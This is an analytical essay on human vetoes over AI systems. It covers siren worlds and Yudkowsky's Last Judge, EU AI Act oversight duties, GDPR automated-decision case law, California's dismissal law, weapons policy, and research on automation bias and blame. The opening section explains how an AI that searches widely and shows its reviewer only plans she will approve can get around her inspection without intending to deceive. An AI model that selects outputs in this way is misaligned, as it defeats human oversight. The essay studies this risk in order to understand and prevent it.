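An AI system that accepts every veto can still get around its reviewer if it shows her only plans she will approve. This can happen whenever a system searches a very large number of plans for the one that looks best, even if it has no intention to deceive.

Suppose there are a billion possible plans. Ten million are good and would pass the reviewer's inspection. The other 990 million are bad, and she would reject 99.999% of them, all but 10,000. If she inspects plans in random order and accepts the first that passes, the chance that it is bad is only about 0.1%.

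Now suppose the system searches all billion plans and shows her only the one that would impress her most. Her inspection removes nothing, because any plan that ranked first would pass. The danger then depends on which plans rank highest. These may well include many of the 10,000, because a good plan's appeal is limited by the need to work, while a plan that only has to look good is free of that limit.

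Stuart Armstrong uses the term "siren world" for an outcome that looks irresistible but hides something terrible. In his thought experiment, a malicious AI designs one to get past human inspectors. He points out that a malicious AI isn't necessary, because such outcomes are already among the possibilities and a wide enough search will find them. He uses "marketing world" for an outcome that the search selects purely for its power to persuade, whether or not it conceals anything.

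A reviewer's hit rate on ordinary errors is therefore a poor predictor of how well she will spot flaws in a heavily optimised plan. If a coding agent writes one program and submits it for review, she has a fair chance of spotting a bug. But if the agent writes 10,000 versions and submits the one that a model of her preferences scores highest, any remaining bugs are likely to be ones she wouldn't notice.

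Armstrong's remedy is for the system to search fewer plans. Among 1,000 plans drawn at random from the billion, there would be about ten good ones that pass inspection and only a 1% chance of any bad one that passes. Choosing the best-looking of those 1,000 would be fairly safe. However, the system would probably miss the best plans, and searching more widely for them would also turn up dangerous ones more often.

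#### The last judge

Yudkowsky (2004) describes an extreme version of this problem in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In case the plan went wrong, he considered appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or stop it with a single bit.

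The judge could approve a siren world, or reject a good future because it shocked her. Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have judged the America of 2000. Interracial marriage would have horrified many of them, including most of those who wanted to abolish slavery. He expects that any good distant future would contain something that horrifies people today, and he doubts that he would answer ten hard questions about such a future correctly. He leaves open whether the theory would require a judge.

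He did want the AI's own procedure to require less agreement among people to prevent something than to steer the world towards a particular outcome. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, he wanted the AI to call a programmer or shut itself down safely.

A forum post, *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, considers a variant in which the judge is a predicted, better-informed version of a real person. It warns that the off switch might fail because its designers misunderstood what they were predicting, and that people who trusted the judge to catch any mistake might launch an AI they would otherwise have held back. It also warns that the judge might keep saying no until the team, afraid that a rival was about to launch something worse, concluded the switch was faulty and disabled it.

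## What does the law require of a human veto?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to build a human veto into systems that it classes as high-risk, and to put a suitable person in charge of it. Data protection laws instead mostly restrict decisions in which no person takes part. That gives companies a reason to add a person who does very little, so courts and regulators have had to decide how much that person must do for the involvement to count.

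### The AI Act

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's text as of 27 July 2026, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. These include many of the systems used in hiring, lending, education and border control. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

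Most of Article 14 concerns the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to take, or do both. Article 26 then requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If a bank buys a lending program, the developer must provide a way to reject its recommendations, and the bank must assign a loan officer who is free to reject them in practice.

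As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the overseer to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts "in a safe state"

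The words "safe state" rule out a button that cuts the power if that would leave people in danger. Article 14 doesn't define a safe state, so each provider has to work out what it means for its own product. A guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, includes a smart insulin pump among its examples. A patient still needs insulin after the AI stops, so a safe state might mean returning to a dose set by her doctor.

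The duty on automation bias concerns only reviewers' awareness of the bias, so a provider might argue that an on-screen warning meets it, even if reviewers catch no more errors as a result. The provider would still have a general duty to make effective oversight possible, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

#### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Either person can therefore veto the match by refusing to confirm it.

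Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only one false match in 100. But two strangers who look alike may fool both reviewers, and a second reviewer who knows the first said yes may look less carefully. Either effect would bring the rate closer to one in ten, so it matters that the reviewers check separately.

The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refused entry.

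#### Dates and standards

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

European standards bodies are also writing a technical standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The Act presumes that a provider complies if it follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised. AESIA described prEN 18229-1 as still under development in December 2025, and offered its own guide, which isn't legally binding, in the meantime.

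#### Does an override need a reason?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the overseer be able to disregard an output "in any particular situation", and it doesn't make that power depend on an explanation. A loan officer who overrides a system's approval of a loan because something in the interview troubled her is using the system as the Act intends. For face matches, Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified the result, but not to record why they accepted or rejected it.

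Other rules may still require a reason. Article 14 obliges a provider to make an override possible. It doesn't prevent an employer from asking staff to explain their overrides, and it doesn't excuse a loan officer who refuses applicants because of their ethnicity. Under Article 86, if a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly and adversely affects someone, that person can in most cases ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the program recommended a loan and the officer refused it, lawyers could argue over whether her decision was based on the output. If it was, "something felt wrong" would be a poor explanation of the decision's main elements.

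### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. This right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. It does not apply where a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

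The word "solely" in Article 22 is difficult to interpret. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, human oversight takes a decision outside the article only if it is meaningful. The person carrying it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A bank therefore can't take its refusals outside Article 22 just by having an employee click "confirm" on each one.

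Even someone who meets this test on paper may simply follow the system's recommendations. The EDPS gives the example of HART, a program that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed the program's rating. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it made the decisions itself, and add safeguards to match. The EDPS offers this as design advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

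#### SCHUFA

The EU's Court of Justice heard a case in which the score and the final decision came from different organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a poor score, and a bank refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it merely supplied information while its customers made the decisions.

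In its judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because the applicant would have to ask the lender to explain a calculation that only SCHUFA could explain.

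The judgment doesn't define how strongly a lender must rely on a score. Suppose a bank refuses 990 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. Its staff may be following the score, or they may have examined each file and found that the score was nearly always right. The refusal rate would be the same either way, so a court would need to know what else the staff looked at and whether they ever reached a view of their own.

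#### The right to an explanation

In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled (C-203/22) that the customer must therefore receive a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data Dun & Bradstreet used and how.

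The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. For example, a company might explain that she would have passed if she had lived at her present address for two years instead of six months. A formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

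This right belongs to the person affected, and neither judgment requires a company to show its reasons to a reviewer. But a company that can explain a refusal to a customer could also show the explanation to an employee before it sends the refusal.

The GDPR's right to an explanation is most certain to apply when no person took a meaningful part in the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the gap by covering decisions that people make using a high-risk system's output.

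In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so it wouldn't settle how much a reviewer has to do. It is separate from the law that amended the AI Act and needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

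### Britain and California

The UK inherited Article 22 and has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't qualify.

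The Act also allows most solely automated decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about a significant decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. This moves the human veto from before the decision to after it. Suppose a lender automatically refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and one in five of the 50 asks for a review. Even a perfect reviewer would correct only 10 of the errors, because the other 40 people didn't ask for a review.

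California's privacy regulator has written a more specific test. Its regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about matters such as loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. A person's involvement takes a decision outside the rules only if she knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A manager who has that authority but clicks "approve" without reading the output therefore doesn't meet the test.

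Businesses that already use technology covered by these rules have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people about the technology in advance, explain its use on request and usually let them opt out. In some cases, a business can refuse an opt-out if it lets people appeal the decision to a qualified person who can overturn it.

#### Dismissal by software

In September 2026 California enacted the No Robo Bosses Act, a law on discipline and dismissal at work that takes effect on 1 July 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025. He called its restrictions "overly broad" and wanted to see first how well the privacy rules worked, according to Elletson (2025), *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. The earlier bill would have covered contractors as well as employees, and almost all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion,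 according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars an employer from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. In making the decision, the employer may not use output that it can't corroborate or that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

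Under Article 14 of the AI Act, an output can stand unless the overseer rejects it. California reverses this default by requiring someone to find support for the output before it can stand. A reviewer who has only the program's score can therefore reject it for lack of support, without explaining what is wrong with it.

The statute's weak point is that the reviewer may use the data that produced the score as support, as well as personnel files, witness interviews or a supervisor's evaluation. Suppose a warehouse program scores a worker as slow because her faulty scanner missed half her parcels. The statute lets the reviewer either check the scanner's log, which would show few parcels and lead her to uphold the wrong score, or ask the supervisor, who would tell her about the scanner.

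The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* also notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies". An employer might say that a score was only one factor among several and skip the corroboration. But according to the text on GovBuddy, once someone has shown in a legal action that the employer used such a system for discipline, the employer has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

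The employer must also tell a dismissed worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed and corroborated the output. On request, the employer must describe the worker's data that the system used. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can also seek damages and court orders. If a proper review costs $30 and only one violation in 20 leads to a penalty, skipping the review costs an average of $25 in penalties, so the penalty alone may not deter a large employer.

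### Human judgement over weapons

The US Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and a commander can exercise judgment in advance by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to use the weapon.

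Under the directive, a weapon should also complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it should end the engagement or ask the operator for further instructions. Operators need training, controls they can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but certain supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles from fast attacks by targeting equipment such as missiles are exempt.

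The Patriot shootings show how much these words leave undecided. One could argue that the army had exercised its judgement earlier, when it decided where to deploy its batteries and under what rules, but those decisions did not correct the wrong label on a crew's screen.

#### The review conference of November 2026

Countries have discussed rules on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the treaty's group of government experts, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

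On 4 September 2026 the experts agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair told delegates that the elements require human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, require that users can understand a weapon's anticipated effects, and include measures on accountability.

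Governments interpret the requirement very differently. Russia agreed that human control matters but wanted each state to choose its own methods. Austria welcomed the text but complained that a few delegations had forced important paragraphs out at the last minute. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate denied that the wording creates any new legal standard or requires constant, direct human control. If that reading prevails, a state could comply without giving anyone a veto once the weapon is in the air.

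The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules, although seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating them. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a stronger text.

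The decision still goes somewhat further than the earlier mandate, which had the experts only formulate elements. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they can now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a negotiating mandate and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before in a UN General Assembly committee.

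### Authority, competence, time and reasons

The rules differ most in how exactly they describe the person who holds the veto.

| | Authority | Competence | Time | Reasons or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required | Required, with training | No minimum | Must be able to interpret the output |
| GDPR | Required by regulators' guidelines | Required by regulators' guidelines | No minimum | Should consider all relevant data |
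| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | No minimum | Not specified |
| California privacy rules | Required | Must know how to interpret and use the output | No minimum | Must analyse the output and other relevant information |
| California dismissal law | A finding that the output is wrong bars its use | Not specified | No minimum | Must have data or other evidence to corroborate the decision |
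| US Directive 3000.09 | Must be able to exercise judgement | Training required | No minimum | Understandable controls and feedback on the system's status |

None of these laws fully guarantees that a reviewer will see why the system reached its output. The California privacy rules come closest to a useful requirement, because a reviewer with other relevant information can check an unexplained output against it. The AI Act places more emphasis on understanding the system, which helps a reviewer know when it tends to fail but may not help her find a mistake in a particular case.

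The lack of a minimum review time is a more serious omission. Suppose a delivery company's program recommends dismissing 400 workers a month, and one trained manager with full authority has 20 hours to review the cases, or three minutes each. She can open the file and see that the score matches the data, but she doesn't have time to interview a witness. She would still formally meet most of the requirements in the table.

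A court could still decide that three minutes isn't "effective" or "meaningful". The EDPS warns that people can deal with unforeseen situations only if they have enough time to react. A fixed minimum would be hard to write, since ten minutes is ample for reviewing a parking fine but unreasonable for a decision about a missile. But a law could require the organisation to record how many cases each reviewer handles and how long they spend on them, so that a court would at least have evidence to examine.

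### Can a veto make a bad system look acceptable?

The legal scholar Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required meaningful human involvement. Green writes that the evidence suggests people can't perform the oversight these policies expect, and he argues that the policies then legitimise the use of flawed algorithms by creating a false sense of security.

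His argument depends on what would have happened without the promise of oversight. Suppose a benefits agency wants to buy a program that wrongly rejects one claimant in ten. Legislators might refuse, but they approve the purchase after the agency assures them that a caseworker will review every rejection. If the caseworker catches one error in five, eight claimants in every 100 still lose benefits wrongly, under a program that the legislators would otherwise have turned down. The agency and the developer can also blame the caseworker for missing the errors.

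A worker who reads in California's dismissal notice that a person has corroborated the decision may see little point in contesting it, even if that person only compared the score with the data behind it. AESIA's guide also recommends always keeping a human component, partly to make it easier to manage responsibility and accountability. The person held accountable could have real control over the result, or could be blamed for it without having any. The EDPS explicitly warns against using a human to deflect accountability.

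Green's remedy would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that if the rules were removed, many agencies would keep using algorithms, and claimants would lose their chance of having a person correct a mistake. Even weak reviewers catch some mistakes, as the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County seem to have done when their screens showed the wrong scores. The AI Act also requires providers to meet separate requirements on accuracy, data quality and risk management, so a reviewer isn't a substitute for a sound system. Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after providers meet those requirements.

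This reply works better for the AI Act, which makes human review an additional duty and gives a company no exemption for appointing a reviewer. Under the GDPR and California's privacy rules, a person's involvement can remove protections that would otherwise apply, so a company benefits from exaggerating that person's role. Green's criticism is hard to answer under those laws unless regulators check how reviewers actually work, and few regulators can observe them on the job.

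The two sides agree more than they may appear to, since Green doesn't object to a reviewer who demonstrably catches errors. A legislature could keep the veto and address much of his concern by requiring an agency to show, before it uses a program, what share of the program's errors its reviewers stop. If the share were too low, the agency would have to drop the program or confine it to decisions where a missed error does little harm.

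## Should a person have to justify a veto?

Most of these laws let a reviewer reject an AI's output without saying why, but her employer can still ask for a reason.

A reason lets the person affected reply. If a loan officer overrides a program's approval because the applicant's payslips look forged, he can bring a letter from his employer, but he can do little if she says only that something felt wrong. Reasons also help the people who maintain the program. Suppose officers override it 40 times in a month, and 15 of their notes say the program counted a yearly bonus as monthly income. A developer can fix that fault, which would have been much harder to find without the notes.

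Having to state a reason makes prejudice harder to hide, though only if somebody checks the reason against other cases. An officer might refuse a Black applicant and say it was because he changed jobs twice last year. That sounds innocent until a colleague finds that she approved nine white applicants who had done the same. Without the stated reason, the colleague wouldn't have known which applicants to compare.

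### When only disagreement needs a reason

Suppose the bank asks for a reason only when an officer overrides the program. She can agree with one click, but to disagree she has to write a note that her manager may read. She may also get more blame for some mistakes than for others. Say she gets 10 units of blame for overriding a correct recommendation but only 2 for following a wrong one, because she can point to the program. If *p* is the chance that the program is wrong, overriding is safer for her only if 10(1 − *p*) < 2*p*, or *p* is above about 83%. So she would approve a loan the program recommended even if she thought it was 70% likely to be a mistake.

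#### Bail in Kentucky

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies judges in a similar position. In Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail and describes the case. The judge then sets bail in a few minutes. From March 2011 to June 2013, officers used the same 12 questions to give each defendant a risk score from 0 to 24, which they reported to the judge as low, moderate or high.

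In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could still require money from any defendant, but they had to give a reason to override the recommendation. A few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

Before the law, about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants received this lenient kind of bail. Afterwards the share rose by about 15 percentage points, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants.

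Albright also compared defendants just on either side of the line. Someone who scores 13 is about as risky as someone who scores 14, but only the first received the recommendation. After the law, the gap in lenient bail between these defendants was 12.7 percentage points. It had already been 6.5 points before the law, partly because judges heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, so Albright subtracted this and got 6.2. The law had also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which she estimates judges had previously considered in about 80% of cases. Allowing for that, the recommendation's own effect was between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants who scored 14 received lenient bail, so the recommendation raised the rate by 30 to 40% for marginal cases.

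The recommendation gave judges little new information. Lenient bail rose by about 15 points even for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom any judge would already have recognised as low-risk. Albright attributes this to judges facing less blame for mistakes. Kentucky's judges are elected, and a judge looks foolish if someone she frees commits a crime, while nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done. After June 2011, she could say she had followed the legislature's advice. If she gets 1 unit of blame for jailing someone and 10 for misconduct by someone she released, she minimises her expected blame by releasing only people with less than a 10% chance of misconduct. If the recommendation halves the 10 units to 5, that threshold rises to 20%.

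The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because Albright had no direct measure of blame. The recommendation and the duty to explain an override also began at the same time, so the study can't show how much each contributed. Saying two words on the phone takes little effort, which suggests that most of the effect came from the protection from blame, though a long form might have discouraged overrides by itself.

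The duty to give a reason didn't keep judges' treatment of Black and white defendants equal. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates. The recommendation then raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, and the gap appeared even between people with identical scores. About three quarters of the difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Albright suggests these judges expected the recommendation to give them less political cover. The reason is uncertain, since the pattern was no longer statistically significant once she controlled for rural counties, and the 2025 version omits the racial analysis.

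Shielding people from blame when they follow a recommendation can be useful. Kentucky's legislature wanted fewer people in jail, and its recommendation moved judges in that direction. But a reviewer who is supposed to catch a program's mistakes needs to be free to disagree, and following a wrong recommendation protects her from blame as much as following a right one.

An employer can reduce the imbalance by asking for reasons for some approvals too. If an officer approves 190 recommendations a day and overrides 10, writing a one-minute note on every decision would take more than three hours. Notes on the 10 overrides and 10 random approvals would take 20 minutes, and she wouldn't know in advance which approvals she would have to defend.

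### Can explaining a judgement make it worse?

In Wilson and Schooler (1991), *Thinking too much*, 49 students rated strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts', compared with 0.55 for students who only tasted and rated. In a second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses, and analysing reasons again led to choices further from expert opinion.

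Wilson and Schooler think that people who look for reasons settle on ones that are easy to state, then base their choice on those. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) add that a reason can sway someone just because it comes to mind. If a nurse who can't say what worries her has to write down a reason before calling for help, she may see a normal pulse and temperature on the chart and talk herself out of the call.

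Later experiments had mixed results. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that explicit reasoning made people worse at an "intuitive" task but better at an "analytic" one. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, asked people for reasons before they rated their options and found no significant effect, though this was not an exact replication of the jam experiment. None of this work concerns errors by AI, and findings about preferences for jam may not apply to suspicions of fraud.

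The evidence is still a reason to let people act on their unease before asking them to explain it, particularly if the judgement rests on a face, a sound or a general impression. Asking for reasons first will probably help when the judgement depends on arithmetic or a written rule. For example, a clerk asked to explain why an invoice's total is right will have to add it up.

### What the reviewer should answer for

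Holding someone accountable for a decision is different from making them write out their reasons first. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students work with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong advice. Students who knew they would have to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. They checked more, and so made fewer mistakes both when the aid missed an event and when it gave wrong advice.

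*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students who identified targets in a simulated battle. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

Professionals may respond less to being held accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling airline pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect in simulated flights. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people in general. Wilkins points out in a thesis on the subject that most research on accountability concerns people's dealings with other people, and surprisingly little concerns automation.

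It also matters whom the reviewer answers to. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think harder if they learn of it before forming an opinion and don't know what their audience wants to hear. When they do know, they tend to say what will please. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla also note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that anticipating someone else's preferences can make decisions worse. A caseworker whose manager bought the program and plainly hopes it will save money will have a good idea which answer the manager prefers.

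Reviewers who have to answer only for their overrides can stay out of trouble by never overriding, and those judged on speed have a reason to skip the checking. An employer should therefore tell reviewers beforehand that someone with no stake in the program will check whether their decisions, including approvals, were right.

### Jury selection as a test of unexplained vetoes

Courts have centuries of experience with unexplained vetoes. In a peremptory challenge, a lawyer removes a potential juror without giving a reason. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone defended the practice partly because people form "sudden impressions and unaccountable prejudices" from someone's looks and gestures, and a prisoner on trial for his life should have a jury he could trust.

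American prosecutors also used these challenges to keep Black people off juries. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), a prosecutor had removed all four Black people from the pool at the trial of James Batson, a Black man, leaving an all-white jury. The US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not remove jurors because of their race, and set out a procedure in three steps:

- The defence points to facts that suggest discrimination, such as a pattern of removals.
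- The prosecutor gives a reason that has nothing to do with race.
- The judge decides whether the removal was discriminatory.

Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but warned that prosecutors could easily make up reasons. He wanted to abolish peremptory challenges. In 1995 the court made it easier to make up reasons by ruling in *Purkett v. Elem* that the reason given at the second step needn't be persuasive or even plausible. The prosecutor in that case had objected to a man's long hair and beard. A training handout for prosecutors in North Carolina listed acceptable reasons, including a juror's clothes, folded arms and lack of eye contact.

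Courts have exposed invented reasons mainly by examining evidence beyond the reason itself. An all-white jury in Georgia sentenced Timothy Foster, a Black man, to death in 1987. Almost 20 years later, his lawyers obtained the prosecution's notes and found that someone had highlighted the names of the Black prospective jurors. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour in 2016. In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the court relied partly on the fact that, over six trials of the same man, prosecutors had removed 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors they could have removed.

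Washington State adopted a stricter rule in 2018. If a lawyer objects to a juror's demeanour, such as inattention or a bad attitude, the judge or the opposing lawyer must confirm having seen it, or the reason is invalid. The lawyer must point out the behaviour promptly so that others can check it. Similarly, if a loan officer distrusts an applicant's manner, a bank could have a colleague speak to the applicant before anyone refuses the loan.

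Other places have ended or restricted unexplained vetoes in jury selection, known as peremptory challenges. England and Wales abolished them for the defence in 1988, although prosecutors kept a limited power to set jurors aside. Arizona abolished them for both sides from January 2022. Lawyers in both places can still have a juror removed for cause if they persuade the judge that the juror is unsuitable.

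The lawyers who used these vetoes had unusually bad incentives. A trial lawyer wants to win, so she may gain from removing a fair juror, while a nurse gains nothing from calling a doctor to a healthy patient. Lawyers also never learn how the people they removed would have voted, so their hunches have little chance to improve. The history is therefore weak evidence against accepting a nurse's worry, but much stronger evidence that requiring a reason won't stop a prejudiced reviewer who knows what to write.

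### Who takes the blame when nobody stops the system

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person who takes the blame protects the system and the company behind it.

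On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. She could have braked at any moment without justifying it to anyone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. But the software kept switching its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and failed to predict her path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Vasquez looked up about a second before the impact.

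The board found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers inadequately, and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the staff in each test car from two people to one.

In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

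Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description, since her brakes worked and the board thought an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching for hours for a rare failure. Only Uber could have put a second person in the car or made its software brake sooner, and punishing her alone did nothing to change those decisions.

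The Kentucky judges had the opposite experience, because the recommendation took some of the blame off them. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that accountability could erode if computers weaken users' sense of responsibility. An employer has to avoid both problems. It can fairly ask a reviewer whether she checked what she had the time and information to check, but it should take responsibility for the workload, the screen and the errors that a careful person would still miss.

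### Pausing first and explaining later

A compromise is to let anyone pause a decision without giving a reason, but to require reasons before the pause becomes a refusal. This fits the evidence on timing, because the reviewer acts while her impression is fresh and someone looks for its cause afterwards. It also requires less proof when less is at stake, so a clerk could hold an invoice for a day on a hunch that wouldn't justify dropping the supplier.

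If possible, someone other than the person who intervened should make the final decision. Someone who has held up a loan may feel she has to find a reason to refuse it or else admit she wasted everyone's time. The colleague making the decision can start by asking what she noticed, which is easier to answer honestly than a demand to justify herself.

The pause also needs a deadline. If nobody finds a good reason to refuse the loan within two days, the bank should grant it, even though a few real frauds will get through. An applicant shouldn't lose a loan because of a suspicion he can't answer. But if a programmer blocks an AI agent from deleting a database and never works out why she was worried, the company can let her veto stand if it is willing to pay for the storage, because no outsider has a claim to the deletion.

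Prejudice can affect whom an officer pauses instead of whom the bank refuses. Suppose an officer pauses the applications of 20 of every 100 Black applicants and 5 of every 100 white ones, and the bank eventually approves them all. No one has been unfairly refused, but Black applicants have been delayed four times as often, and some may have lost the house they wanted to buy. The bank can detect this by counting pauses for each group, as the Supreme Court counted juror removals in the Flowers case, without asking the officer to explain any individual pause.

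#### When waiting does harm

A pause is a poor compromise if the delay does serious damage. A judge who is uneasy about releasing a defendant, for example, can't just keep him in jail until she works out why. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that a defendant can lose his job after even a few days in jail, and that people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. In one Kentucky case she describes, a man who couldn't pay $7,500 spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

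Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so their software also had a pause. When it detected an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard. It detected that a crash was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and the pause took up most of that time.

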